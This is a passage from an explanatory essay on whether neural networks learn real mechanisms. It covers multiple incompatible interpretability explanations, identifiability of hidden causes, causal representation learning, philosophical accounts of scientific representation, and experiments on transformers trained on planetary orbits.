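Several incompatible explanations may also fit the same network. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) looked for every possible explanation of some very small networks. One had two hidden layers of three units each and computed "exclusive or", like the network that predicts from two switches whether a staircase lamp is on.

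The researchers first searched for circuits, parts of the network that still give the right answers when the rest is removed. They found 85, then tried to label each unit in a circuit as a logical operation, such as AND or OR. A unit's activation can support more than one label. For example, a unit that adds the two inputs takes the value 0, 1 or 2. It is an OR unit if both 1 and 2 count as "on", but an AND unit if only 2 does. The labels of later units have to be consistent with this choice, which rules out some combinations. On average, about 536 combinations per circuit remained, or more than 45,000 in total.

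They also worked in the other direction, starting with two algorithms for "exclusive or" and searching the network for states that passed interchange interventions, tests that copy a state from one run into another. Both algorithms passed perfectly, and the search found 159 ways of matching them to the network.

Larger networks made the problem worse. When the researchers widened the hidden layers from two units to five, the median number of circuit explanations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several logical operations at once reduced the number, but only up to about four operations.

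One reply is that an explanation doesn't have to be unique. Williams and colleagues would judge a decomposition of a network by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention. This reply works when the explanations are at different levels, as when one biologist describes an organ and another describes its cells. Méloux and colleagues, however, deliberately compared contradictory explanations at the same level. The contradiction may not matter to an engineer who only wants to control the network, but it matters to someone who wants to learn how the staircase lamp is wired, because the two algorithms correspond to different wirings.

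Another reply is that some explanations are better than others. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, discuss a real case in which two teams gave inconsistent accounts of the same network. They recommend comparing explanations by qualities such as simplicity and success on new observations. They also value explanations that are hard to vary, meaning that no small change would improve the balance between accuracy and complexity. Méloux and colleagues doubt that simplicity is enough, because it did not single out one explanation in their experiments. They see more promise in stricter tests that would require researchers to account for the parts of the network an explanation leaves out. Nanda and colleagues did some of this when they removed the frequencies that were irrelevant according to their explanation.

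A theory of training might also help by predicting which of the possible solutions a network will learn. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, expect such a theory to play the role of physics in the study of networks, and mechanistic interpretability the role of biology. They cite similarities in what different networks learn as evidence that the theory is emerging, but describe present understanding as primitive.

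### Translations that fit anything

The other technical objection concerns the map that causal abstraction uses to translate a network's activations into the variables of a simpler algorithm. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if this map can be arbitrarily complex, then under fairly weak assumptions any network matches any algorithm that gives the same outputs.

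The main assumption is that different inputs produce different hidden states. A sufficiently complicated map can then do the computation that the researchers attribute to the network. It can identify the input from the hidden state and compute the value that the algorithm's variable should have. For an intervention, it can select a hidden state that leads to the required output.

Sutter and colleagues confirmed this with language models whose weights were random. The task was to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", where the answer is "Mary". An untrained model cannot do the task, yet with a complicated map it matched the algorithm for it on 100 per cent of interventions.

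The problem does not arise if researchers allow only linear maps, which can rotate and stretch the space of activations but not bend it. It therefore does not undermine the main results on modular addition and the spring, which rest on linear readings of the activations. But other studies have found nonlinearly encoded information that a linear map would miss. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how complicated a map should be.

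Their own experiments suggest a partial answer. As training progressed, simpler maps were enough for a perfect match, so the complexity of the map indicates something about what a model has learned. Researchers can also run the same search on an untrained network and discount any match that appears there too. In some cases they can fix the translation in advance. The discrete logarithm, for example, comes from the mathematics of multiplication, so nobody can adjust it to fit a particular network.

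### From the network to the world

Kieval objects that these methods explain the model, not its target. Ayonrinde and Jaburi largely agree with Kieval about their own aims, since they define mechanistic interpretability as explaining networks and treat the subject a network is applied to as secondary. In Duede's terms, their explanations are model-directed.

Williams and colleagues give part of the argument for going further by distinguishing the content of a representation from its vehicle, the internal activity that carries it. Saying that a unit detects curves describes both the network and the images, so an explanation that uses such representations already refers to the world.

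However, researchers can identify the content only if they know what to look for. Cammarata and colleagues could recognise curve detectors because they knew what curves were. Networks trained on modular multiplication looked uninterpretable when people tried the wrong concept, until someone arranged the numbers differently, using a concept mathematicians already knew. Boge worries about cases where the right concept is not familiar to anyone.

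Even a correct description of the content can fail to show which mechanism the network has learned, as it did with the sums. It helps if the network contains a quantity that people can check outside it, such as ω₀² for the spring. In the matrix exponential from the example above, the coefficient of x in the new velocity is −2, and the coefficient of v in the new position is 0.5. Dividing the first by the second gives −4, which is −ω₀². For a real spring, ω₀² is the stiffness divided by the mass, so a physicist who extracted these coefficients from a network could compare the result with measurements made with a ruler and scales.

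## The view that built-in assumptions or interventions are needed

A physicist can look for a spring's stiffness inside a network because earlier physicists worked out which quantities matter for springs. Where nobody has done this, a network can't in general find the right quantities from the data alone. Mathematicians have proved this, because very different hidden causes can produce exactly the same observations. Something else has to favour one set of causes, such as an assumption that people build into the learning or data from situations in which something has changed. In philosophy, Kieval makes the related argument that a network represents its subject only if knowledge of that subject has shaped the network's design.

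### Two machines that print the same discs

Suppose a machine prints grey discs. Before each one it sets two dials, which the people who collect the discs cannot see. The settings s₁ and s₂ vary independently, and each follows a standard normal distribution (a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1). The first dial controls size and the second brightness:

radius = 20 + 2s₁ millimetres

brightness = 50 + 10s₂ per cent

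Now rotate the two settings by 45° to get two new quantities:

u = (s₁ + s₂)/√2

v = (s₂ − s₁)/√2

The variance of u is (1 + 1)/2 = 1, and so is the variance of v. Their covariance is half the variance of s₂ minus half the variance of s₁, which is 0. Sums of independent normal variables are normal, and jointly normal variables with zero covariance are independent. So u and v are also two independent standard normal variables, and a second machine could have them as its dials:

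radius = 20 + 1.41(u − v) millimetres

brightness = 50 + 7.07(u + v) per cent

If s₁ and s₂ are both 1, the first machine prints a disc with a radius of 22 millimetres and a brightness of 60 per cent. The second machine prints the same disc when u is 1.41 and v is 0. The two machines print every kind of disc equally often, so no one could tell from any number of discs which machine printed them. But turning a single dial on the second machine changes both size and brightness. A network with hidden units for u and v could reproduce the first machine's discs perfectly, although neither unit would match one of that machine's dials.

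Most people would guess that the discs came from the first machine because they already think in terms of size and brightness, which is knowledge from outside the data.

A statistical model is identifiable if different values of its parameters always produce different distributions of data. *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* (Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti, 2023) gives a simple example of a model that isn't. A computer draws a number from a bell curve and reports "heads" if it is above zero. A curve with mean 1 and standard deviation 1 gives heads 84 per cent of the time, as does one with mean 2 and standard deviation 2, so even an infinite number of tosses would not reveal the mean.

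The rotation works because a cloud of points from two independent standard normal variables is round, so it looks the same after being rotated. If each dial on the first machine took all values between −1 and 1 equally often, the cloud would be a square. Then u could reach its maximum of 1.41 only if both dials were at 1, which would force v to be 0. So u and v would not be independent, and a learner built on the assumption that the dials are independent could rule them out as the dials. Independent component analysis uses this idea to separate signals that have been added together, such as those from different sources in a brain recording. The mixture must be linear (a weighted sum), and at most one of the causes can be normally distributed. Even then, the method cannot recover the causes' order, scale or sign.

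### Nonlinear mixtures

The pixels of a photograph are nonlinear mixtures of the things in it, rather than weighted sums. In 1999, Aapo Hyvärinen and Petteri Pajunen proved that for nonlinear mixtures, the shape of the data's distribution is no longer enough to recover the sources. They used a construction that the mathematician Georges Darmois had found in the 1950s.

Children's height and weight are related, but a child's weight percentile among children of the same height is independent of height, because at every height a tenth of the children are in the lowest tenth, and so on up the scale. A learner that looks for two independent causes could therefore settle on height and the weight percentile. It could also settle on weight and a height percentile, or start from some mixture of height and weight. The same construction works for any number of measurements. Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and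 Morioka (2023) point out in *Nonlinear independent component analysis for principled disentanglement in unsupervised deep learning* that it would always allow the first measurement to be one of the hidden causes, which is absurd.

Many deep learning researchers once hoped to "disentangle" images, which means giving each factor, such as an object's shape or position, its own variable in the network. In *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved that any set of two or more independent hidden factors has infinitely many alternatives. Each alternative has the same distribution and can generate exactly the same data, but every factor in it depends on all the original ones. Without labels, a learner has no basis for choosing between these sets. Locatello and colleagues conclude that it needs assumptions,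 and that these must match how the data came about.

They then trained more than 12,000 networks on seven sets of images whose factors they knew, using six methods, six settings for each method and 50 random starting points. The choice of method accounted for only 37 per cent of the variation in how well the networks separated the factors. Method and setting together accounted for 59 per cent, and the random start accounted for the rest. Some networks separated the factors well, but the researchers found no way to identify them without already knowing the factors. The methods are now old, but the theorem also applies to newer ones that rely on the same information.

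Training a network to predict the future does not remove the difficulty, and *The Predictive-Causal Gap* (2026) describes cases in which it makes matters worse. In these cases, a network has to summarise a small system together with its surroundings. If the surroundings are easier to predict, the network uses its limited capacity to represent them instead of the system. With up to 100 background variables, almost none of the summary depended on the system, and scaling up did not help. The paper calls this a gap between prediction and causation, which is a little misleading because the surroundings also help produce the data. The summary is poor only as a description of the system the researchers wanted to study.

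### What makes hidden causes recoverable

The proofs assume that every observation comes independently from the same distribution. Real data often have more structure, which can rule out the false causes. The table shows how four kinds of extra information would reveal that u and v are the wrong dials for the first disc machine.

| Extra information | Example | What happens to u and v |
|---|---|---|
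| Time structure | The size dial drifts, with a correlation of 0.9 from one disc to the next, while the machine sets brightness afresh each time | u has a correlation of −0.45 with the next disc's v |
| An auxiliary variable | On Mondays the size dial has a variance of 4 instead of 1 | u and v have a correlation of −0.6 on Mondays |
| An intervention | Someone fixes the brightness dial at 0 | u and v become exact opposites |
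| A sparse change | Someone turns up the brightness dial by 1 between two discs and leaves the other dial alone | Both u and v rise by 0.71 |

The true dials stay independent in the first three cases, and only one dial changes in the fourth. A learner that requires its hidden causes to behave this way will reject u and v.

Each remedy works only under certain conditions. If both dials drifted at the same rate, the correlation of −0.45 would disappear. An early proof for nonlinear mixtures therefore required every cause to have its own pattern over time, which Hyvärinen and colleagues consider unrealistic in many cases. Later proofs dropped this requirement but assume the causes are sufficiently non-normal.

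An auxiliary variable can be anything recorded that changes how the causes vary, such as which patient or country the data came from. One method, time-contrastive learning, cuts a recording into segments and trains a network to tell which segment each observation belongs to. The network has to learn how the segments differ, and researchers can work out the causes from what it learns, provided there are more segments than causes. In the simplest models, they recover only the square of each cause, so they cannot tell a value of 2 from a value of −2.

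Researchers can also restrict how the causes produce the observations. *Towards Interpretable Deep Generative Models via Causal Representation Learning* (Moran and Aragam, 2025) describes "anchor features", which are observations that each depend on only one hidden cause. In the study of gene activity, for example, an anchor might be a gene that takes part in a single biological process. If every cause has at least two anchors, a rotation would destroy this pattern, so a linear model becomes identifiable. Researchers don't need to know beforehand which features are anchors, because anchors vary together more closely than other features do.

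### Causes that affect one another

Independence is often the wrong assumption. Weather stations at higher altitudes record lower temperatures, so altitude and temperature are correlated. A method that assumes the causes are independent could not return both. It might instead return altitude and how warm a place is for its altitude.

Causal representation learning tries to recover hidden variables and the causal relations between them from raw data such as pixels. Schölkopf and colleagues start from the principle that a causal process consists of separate mechanisms, each of which can change without altering the others. In their example, weather stations in Austria and Switzerland stand at different altitudes, but altitude affects temperature in much the same way in both countries. A model that derives temperature from altitude therefore needs only one of its two parts changed to move from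 one country to the other, while a model that derives altitude from temperature needs both changed. This makes the difference between the countries evidence about which variable is the cause. They hypothesise more generally that small changes in data usually come from changes in only a few mechanisms. This empirical claim could be false in a particular field.

Scientists can make such changes deliberately. In Perturb-seq, biologists disable or adjust chosen genes, then measure the activity of thousands of genes in single cells. Moran and Aragam suggest treating each group of genes whose activity rises and falls together as one hidden cause, and using the experiments to learn how the groups affect each other.

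Much of the theory concerns how many interventions are enough. *Incorporating Interventional Independence Improves Robustness against Interventional Distribution Shift* (2025) reviews a proof that requires two separate interventions on each hidden cause, as well as ordinary data. *Beyond identifiability* (Lee, Jin and Aragam, 2026) shows that far fewer are needed for linear mixtures. The number grows only with the logarithm of the number of causes, even if each intervention affects several causes and nobody knows which. This is plausible because three interventions can affect seven causes in seven different patterns. The paper's guarantees also hold for limited data, whereas most earlier proofs assumed unlimited data.

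According to *A Dialogue between Causal and Traditional Representation Learning* (2026), even the best result usually possible, in which each learned variable matches one true cause, leaves the variables' order and scale arbitrary. With weaker information, a learner may recover only groups of causes, without separating the causes within each group. *Discrete Causal Representations from Heterogeneous Domains* (2026) describes such partial results, imprecise interventions and small samples as the norm in practice.

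The practical record is much weaker than the theory. Researchers have mostly tested new methods on artificial data that they generated to fit their assumptions. In *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System*, Gamella, Bing and Runge (2025) instead built a tunnel with a coloured lamp at one end, a camera and two rotating polarising filters. The five hidden causes were the strengths of the red, green and blue light and the angles of the two filters. The researchers set all five, so they knew the true values.

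None of the three methods tested consistently recovered the causes. The first used interventions on each cause and 60,000 images. It scored 0.891 with simulated images but only 0.285 with real ones, where 1 means perfect recovery, and its five runs on the real images produced very different causal graphs. The method assumes there is no noise, and the simulator added none, so noise in the real images probably explains the failure. The second method compared different instruments' readings of the same event. It recovered the colours but not the filter angles. The third used sequences in time and failed even on the simulated data.

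A network trained with the true values of the five causes as labels could recover them all from the images, so the images contained the necessary information. Gamella and colleagues had also arranged the causes and interventions to suit the methods. These results don't refute the theorems, because the real tunnel violated their assumptions. But scientists who study cells or climates have less control over causes and interventions, and seldom have the true values to check their results against.

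### What a robust agent must know

Conversely, a system that copes well with a wide range of interventions must already contain causal knowledge. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves a theorem to this effect, which the barometer can illustrate.

Suppose a skipper is deciding whether to sail. Sailing is worth 1 in calm weather and −1 in a storm, and staying in port is worth 0, so the skipper should sail if the chance of a storm is below 0.5. The skipper then learns that someone will push the barometer's needle down. The chance of a storm is still 0.31, so sailing is worth 0.69 − 0.31 = 0.38 on average. A skipper who treats the needle as if it had fallen by itself puts the chance of a storm at 0.66, stays in port and forgoes that 0.38. This shortfall from the best possible decision is called regret.

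Now suppose someone will push the needle down and also, with probability m, bring on a storm. The chance of a storm becomes m + (1 − m) × 0.31. A perfect skipper stops sailing once m passes 0.275, because the chance of a storm then exceeds 0.5. An onlooker who sees the skipper switch at that point can work out the chance of a storm when someone only pushes the needle down, which is (0.5 − 0.275)/(1 − 0.275) = 0.31. Richens and Everitt show that with enough mixtures of interventions like this one, an onlooker can recover the whole causal graph and all its probabilities, for every variable that affects the agent's success.

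The theorem has several conditions:

- The agent chooses optimally after every "local" intervention, meaning one that changes a variable by a rule that ignores the other variables, and after every random mixture of these.
- It knows which intervention or mixture has taken place.
- Its decision does not affect the environment, just as the skipper's choice does not affect the weather.
- The best decision depends on how likely the different states of the environment are.
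- The environment is not one of the rare, finely tuned exceptions in which a cause has no effect on the agent's average success.

If the agent is only nearly optimal, the recovered model is approximate. Its errors grow in proportion to the regret when the regret is small, and it may omit weak causal links. Conversely, an accurate causal model is enough to find good decisions after such interventions.

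The theorem is more than a restatement of its assumptions, because the proof does not require the agent to reason causally or to have a particular design. But it concerns the information in an agent's decisions, not how the agent is built, so it does not guarantee that a network has internal states that match the causes. A huge table listing the best decision for every intervention would also satisfy the theorem, like the table that predicts every position in tic-tac-toe. The theorem also does not explain how an agent could become this capable. Richens and Everitt stress that an agent cannot learn a causal model that its training data leave undetermined.

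A follow-up, *General agents contain world models* (2025), reaches a similar result for agents that pursue a wide range of goals. But it also proves that an agent that optimizes only for the immediate outcome can act optimally without learning how its environment changes.

Richens and Everitt hope that people will one day extract causal models from highly capable systems. They mention AlphaFold, which has not improved understanding of how proteins fold, according to a study they cite. Their theorem would apply only to a system that also made the right decisions after interventions on all the relevant variables, which is a much stronger requirement than predicting structures accurately.

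### The missing step in scientific representation

Kieval approaches the problem from the philosophy of science. He asks what entitles people to draw conclusions about the world from a model, and starts with an account by Kareem Khalifa, Jared Millson and Mark Risjord. They hold that a model is a scientific representation only if a scientific community has secured five entitlements. In the river example, an engineer who uses the sum x + y + z to predict the flow at the town would need all five:

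- Derivation: the engineer can draw a conclusion from the model, for example that the town will receive 6 cubic metres per second.
- Characterisation: the parts of the model have a meaning in the light of what people know about the river, so that x + y stands for the flow in the middle stretch.
- Relevance: the model, understood in this way, can answer the question despite its simplifications, such as ignoring evaporation.
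- Measurement: the engineer has a sound way to find the values of x, y and z.
- No defeaters: no known fact undermines the conclusion, such as a leak in the channel.

Kieval argues that people who use generic networks usually lack the second entitlement. They can derive predictions, and their choices of data and design help to secure relevance and measurement, but they do not divide the network into parts that stand for parts of the world. He contrasts these networks with linear statistical models, which can also be too large for anyone to grasp as a whole. Each coefficient in a linear model still measures how much the outcome changes when one factor changes and the others stay the same, whereas the effect of each weight in a deep network depends on many other weights.

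The philosopher Mauricio Suárez has a less demanding account of representation, which might not require characterisation. For him, a model represents something if people can use it to draw inferences about that thing. Kieval thinks generic networks could meet this standard, but that if any inference from one object to another is enough, calling a network a representation means little more than that people rely on its predictions. If the stricter account is right, many successful scientific tools don't represent anything.

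Kieval proposes a solution he calls indirect characterisation. Scientists may be unable to interpret the parts of a trained network, but they can use their knowledge to limit what it can learn. His example is AlphaFold 2, whose designers built in the triangle inequality for the estimated distances between amino acids. If one amino acid is 4 ångströms from a second, and the second is 5 from a third, the first and third can be at most 9 apart. Kieval argues that when a design fits background knowledge, scientists have some reason to believe that the network's internal states track real structure, even if nobody can interpret them. He describes this reason as provisional and specific to each case.

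This is a modest form of characterisation. The triangle inequality holds for any three points in space, so it rules out impossible shapes but does not describe the forces that fold a protein. Kieval also seems undecided about how sharp his distinction is. He writes that networks function as scientific representations only when their design includes theoretical knowledge, but he also writes that generic networks offer "weaker warrant", which suggests a difference of degree.

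A case that Duede discusses also suggests a difference of degree. Physicists have modelled the flow of liquids and gases with particles that hop between points on a grid. The points represent regions of space, but the lines between them represent nothing, and many other details have no counterpart in a real fluid. The model can still explain large-scale patterns of flow. So not every part of a scientific model needs to represent something, though some parts probably do.

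The mathematical results help Kieval's argument by explaining why accurate predictions alone do not settle what a network's parts mean. On the disc machines, dials s₁ and s₂ predict as well as dials u and v. Locatello and colleagues also require assumptions to match the source of the data, much as Kieval requires a design to fit background knowledge.

Even with the proofs, the learned variables still have to be characterised, because a learner that recovers the right causes returns them in an arbitrary order and without names. *Interpretability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* observes that methods for disentangling factors ignore the concepts people use, so their results do not readily come with names. Someone still has to work out, for example, that the second variable is brightness. An intervention can help both to recover a cause and to name it, because a person who changes a known factor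 and sees one learned variable change also learns what that variable stands for.

### Whether the answer was already in the assumptions

If people have to build in knowledge before a network can find the mechanism, perhaps the network only returns what they put in. Beisbart's phrase "explanation in, explanation out" expresses this worry.

Moran and Aragam describe an early way to prevent rotations in linear models, which was to assume that the first measurement depends only on the first hidden cause, the second measurement only on the first two causes, and so on. This makes the answer unique, but it ties the first cause to whichever measurement researchers happened to list first, so listing the measurements in a different order would produce different causes.

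Other assumptions contain much less of the answer. Someone can assume that the disc machine's dials vary independently, and that one of them drifts, without assuming that either dial controls brightness. That has to be learned from the discs. Likewise, the triangle inequality does not specify the shape of any protein. Such assumptions rule out some answers, and data are needed to select among the rest.

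A false assumption is more dangerous than one that rules nothing out, because it may lead a method to return a unique but wrong answer. A method that assumes independent causes will return independent variables even when the true causes are correlated, as altitude and temperature are. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) describes identifiability as a statement about what researchers can reliably recover, not about which entities exist.

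But some assumptions can be tested. If the disc collectors work out the dials from Monday's and Tuesday's discs, they can check whether the same two dials are still independent on Wednesday. If no pair of dials is independent on all three days, the assumption must be wrong. Similar experiments on planetary orbits, where the law of gravitation is known, test whether a network's built-in assumptions affect the mechanism it learns.

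Interventions are less open to the charge of circularity, because someone who fixes the brightness dial does not decide what happens to the discs. The inference still depends on the assumption that the intervention changed only this dial. That is easy to check with a dial, but a drug that biologists use to block one process in a cell may affect several others.

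## Does accurate prediction bring the mechanism with it? Evidence from planetary orbits

Planetary orbits are a good test of whether a network needs built-in assumptions to learn a mechanism, because physicists know the mechanism that produces them. To predict a planet's path accurately, a generic network may have to represent the force that bends it. Or it may predict just as well without representing the force, and learn the force only if its design or training favours that solution.

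Astronomy offers an example of each. In the early seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler found that every planet moves in an ellipse with the sun at one focus. He could predict the planets' positions very accurately but could not explain why they moved that way. Isaac Newton later derived the ellipses from his laws of motion and a law of gravitation:

F = Gm₁m₂/r²

F is the force between two bodies, m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. In MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?* (2025), Keyon Vafa, lead author of *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, explains that Kepler's and Newton's models both "worked really well on one task", but Newton's ideas also worked on new tasks.

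### A network with Newton's laws of motion built in

Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues (2022), in *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning*, trained a network on 30 years of data for the sun, the planets and the larger moons, 31 bodies in all. For each pair of bodies, part of the network takes their relative position and produces a vector. The design treats this vector as a force that obeys Newton's third law, so if the earth pulls the moon one way, the moon pulls the earth equally hard the other way. The network then adds up all the forces on a body and divides the total by a number it has learned for that body. By Newton's second law, this gives the acceleration, so the learned number plays the role of mass.

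The trained network predicted accelerations well, but its simulated orbits drifted from the real ones after several months. Lemos and colleagues then used symbolic regression, a search for a short formula that reproduces a set of numbers, on the part of the network that computes forces. Among more than 100 million candidates, the formula with the best balance of simplicity and accuracy was Newton's law of gravitation. When they replaced the network's force calculation with this formula and estimated the masses again, the average error in the masses fell from 9.1 to 1.6 per cent. The resulting orbits were as accurate as those from Newton's law with the correct masses.

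The errors in mass were largest for bodies such as Venus that hardly affect any others. The sun pulls harder on a heavier planet, but it also takes more force to change that planet's motion, and the two effects cancel. A planet's mass can therefore be inferred only from its effect on the motion of other bodies.

Beisbart had this experiment in mind when he wrote "explanation in, explanation out". He adds that the symbolic regression showed only that some of the network's variables had the values of Newtonian forces, and people had to interpret them as forces. Lemos and colleagues agree that they could not have found the law without building in Newton's second and third laws and the assumption that space has no preferred direction.

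Still, the network's design didn't contain the whole explanation. It would also have allowed a force that fell with the cube of the distance, so the network had to learn the inverse square from the data, along with the masses. The experiment shows that a network can learn a force law when its design already has a place for forces, but it can't show whether accurate prediction would be enough without such a design.

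### A network with no physics built in

Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on the orbits of 10 million simulated solar systems. They divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, covering 50 times the earth's distance from the sun in either direction, and trained the network to predict which bins a planet would be in next. The training data contained 20 billion tokens, the discrete symbols that a transformer processes. On new solar systems, the transformer's predicted positions had an R² above 0.9999.

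To find out whether the network had also learned Newtonian mechanics, they developed the inductive bias probe. Despite its name, it does not read the network's activations. It tests what the network learns from a small amount of new data:

1. Choose the state that is supposed to matter. For an orbit, this is the masses, relative positions and relative velocities.
2. Create many small sets of examples, each with its own rule for turning the state into an output. Vafa and colleagues made 100 sets of 100 examples, and their rules were weighted sums of the numbers in the state.
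3. Fine-tune a separate copy of the network on each set, which means training it further on the new task.
4. Give all the copies the same new sequences, and compare their outputs with those of an "oracle", a simple model that receives the true state.

Whatever rule a copy has learned, it should give the same output for two recordings that end with a planet at the same position and velocity. If the speeds differ, the outputs usually should too. The researchers don't score the copies for accuracy, because a few examples can be consistent with several rules.

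The transformer did poorly. Its copies often gave similar outputs for very different states and different outputs for similar ones. Vafa and colleagues then fine-tuned it to predict the force on each planet in our solar system, giving it the true force at 1 per cent of the points. Its predictions for the other points were also poor.

Finally, they fine-tuned the transformer to predict the strength of the force in 10,000 simulated systems, and applied symbolic regression to five samples of its predictions. They got five different formulas, none close to Newton's. One was cos(cos(2.19m₁)), and three did not contain the distance. When they did the same with an oracle that had the true state, they recovered the correct law all five times.

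The comparison with the oracle isn't quite fair, because the oracle received the planets' masses, while the transformer had to work from positions. In these simulations the planets did not affect each other, so their paths carried almost no information about their masses. Vafa and colleagues partly made up for this by including two true force values from every test system in the fine-tuning data. Since the masses don't change during an orbit, only the effect of distance remained to be learned. They also trained another transformer on pairs of bodies with similar masses, where both bodies move noticeably. The formula for that transformer was m₁/exp(r), which correctly gets weaker with distance but is still wrong.

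Vafa and colleagues conclude that the transformer behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample. That conclusion may be too strong, because the formulas all came from a single fine-tuned network. Symbolic regression returns the best short formula it can find even when no short formula fits well, so one irregular function could produce five unrelated formulas. Either way, the transformer did not predict forces by an inverse-square law.

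### Whether fine-tuning erases the force

Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, blame the fine-tuning. They repeated the orbit experiment but left the trained network unchanged and used a linear probe to read the force from one of its later layers. On 50 test sets with conditions outside the training range, the probe's readings correlated at 0.91 with the true force. A linear probe on the raw coordinates reached only 0.45, so the network had made the force easier to read. After full fine-tuning, the network's own force predictions correlated at 0.05 with the true force. For Jupiter, the correlation was about −0.9, as if the sun pushed the planet away.

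Internò and colleagues found that the fine-tuned network had lost information about the planets' speeds and distances but kept information about mass. They attribute this to the narrow fine-tuning data, in which every star had the mass of the sun. Narrow data could explain the failure on our solar system, but it's a less convincing explanation for the five formulas, because Vafa and colleagues say the star masses in that experiment ranged from half to five times the sun's.

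The unchanged network did not contain an accurate law either. The probe's average error was 24.5 per cent, and for Venus the correlation dropped to about 0.4. When Internò and colleagues applied symbolic regression to the probe's readings, their best formula combined a 1/r² term with sine functions that do not appear in the law of gravitation. Two simpler candidate formulas had no 1/r² term.

These results are evidence that the network had some information about force, but they don't overturn Vafa and colleagues' finding. If a network loses that information when it is trained to report the force, it does not have an inductive bias towards Newtonian mechanics, at least under that kind of training. Fine-tuning can also make a network look better than it is. Internò and colleagues tested networks that had failed to learn how a simulated supernova develops, and a linear probe for the explosion's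 energy was off by 140 per cent on average. Full fine-tuning reduced the error to 18 per cent, presumably by teaching the networks something new.

### Bins, noise and memory

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traces the transformer's failure to the 7,000 bins. A transformer stores a list of numbers for each bin. These lists start out random, so the network has to learn from data which bins are close together. Liu and colleagues found that the transformer published by Vafa and colleagues had only partly learned this. A linear probe recovered the coordinates from the lists with an R² of about 0.86, and in the recovered coordinates a circular orbit appeared as four fuzzy clouds.

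In smaller experiments on simple oscillations, the gap between the map's R² and a perfect 1 grew by a factor of about 2.5 when the number of bins doubled, and shrank by a factor of about 2.2 when the training data doubled.

Liu and colleagues call the poor map a deal breaker, because a network can't calculate gravity without knowing distances. This seems too strong, since the score of 0.86 describes only what enters the first layer, and the later layers predicted positions almost perfectly. Internò and colleagues also recovered approximate forces from one of the later layers.

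The simplest solution is to give a network the coordinates themselves. Vafa and colleagues had tried this and found that bins worked better. Liu and colleagues found that this was because small errors build up when a network uses its own predictions as inputs, until the predicted planet falls into the sun or flies off into space. They added random noise to the input positions during training, which made the network more robust to such errors. With the right amount of noise, continuous coordinates worked better than bins for every amount of training data they tried.

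They then varied the context length, the number of recent positions the network can use. Newton's laws suggest that two are enough, as one step of a simple orbit shows. Suppose a planet circles a star at a distance of 1, and GM, the gravitational constant times the star's mass, is also 1. Someone records its position every 0.2 units of time. The previous position was (0.9801, −0.199) and the current one is (1, 0). A good approximation for a short time step Δt is

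next = 2 × current − previous + acceleration × Δt²

Without gravity, the planet would keep going in a straight line to (1.0199, 0.199). The acceleration at distance r has size GM/r² and points towards the star, so here it is (−1, 0). Multiplying this by 0.2² gives a horizontal shift of −0.04, so the predicted position is (0.9799, 0.199). The true position is (0.9801, 0.199).

With a longer record, a network could use Kepler's method instead. The earlier points lie on a circle of radius 1, and the planet advances by 0.2 radians at each step. The network could continue the circle and get (0.9801, 0.199) exactly, without calculating any force.

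Liu and colleagues trained networks on simulated orbits with GM = 1 and used linear probes to test for both kinds of quantity. The ellipse parameters included the lengths of the two axes and a vector pointing towards the planet's closest approach to the star. The table gives the best layer's R² for each quantity.

| Context length | Ellipse parameters | Force | Forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 positions | 0.998 | About 0.9 | More accurate |
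| 2 positions | About 0.9 | 0.999 | Less accurate |

The longer context predicts better because it makes the network less sensitive to noise. The formula for the next position doubles the current position, so an error of 0.01 in the current position becomes an error of about 0.02 in the predicted one. Fitting an ellipse to 100 points averages out many small errors.

The network with the better forecasts encoded the force less precisely, which is strong evidence that accurate prediction does not guarantee that a network learns the mechanism. A scientist who chose the context length by forecasting accuracy would have picked the network that favours ellipses.

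Liu and colleagues emphasise how little they had to build into their network. They gave it no forces or masses, whereas Lemos and colleagues designed theirs around both. But Liu and colleagues tried a context length of two because they knew that Newton's equation needs only two positions. Researchers studying an unknown mechanism would not know how many positions it needs. They could try several context lengths, but they would need a reason other than forecasting accuracy to prefer the shortest.

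### Whether ellipses are also part of the mechanism

The Keplerian network also captured real structure, although the names "Newtonian" and "Keplerian" may suggest that only the Newtonian network did. An orbit has axes and a point of closest approach, and around a given star, the long axis determines how long the planet takes to complete an orbit. The Keplerian network encodes these quantities with an R² of 0.998.

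The ellipse results from the force, however, and does not steer the planet. The difference matters when something disturbs the orbit. Suppose a collision at (1, 0) increases the planet's speed from 1 to 1.1 without changing its direction. The new long axis is 2a, where

1/a = 2/r − v²/GM = 2 − 1.21 = 0.79

So a is about 1.27, and the planet will now swing out to a distance of 2 × 1.27 − 1, or about 1.53. A Newtonian network needs only two positions from after the collision to predict the new path. At that point, a Keplerian network with a context of 100 positions still has 98 from the old circle, which would distort its prediction unless it had learned in training to ignore them.

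Whether ellipses belong to the data-generating mechanism also depends on whether one counts the physics or the simulation program as the source of the data. Vafa and colleagues describe their orbits as simulations of Newton's laws, but their program calculated each orbit by solving Kepler's equation, which gives a planet's place on its ellipse at any time. A network that encoded ellipses would have matched that program more closely than one that encoded forces. Liu and colleagues' program did calculate the force at every moment, yet their long-context network encoded ellipses better.

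As with the networks that learned to add on a clock, we cannot tell from the data which program produced them, because both programs give the same orbits up to small numerical errors. The force is the better standard for understanding real planets, because it explains both why an undisturbed orbit is an ellipse and what happens after a collision.

### Whether a readable force is a force in use

Liu and colleagues reach a different conclusion from Vafa and colleagues partly because they test for something different. Vafa and colleagues' inductive bias probe tests how a network learns a new task, while Liu and colleagues' linear probe tests what a network's activations contain. Liu and colleagues did not apply the inductive bias probe to their networks, so nobody knows whether the one with a context length of two would pass.

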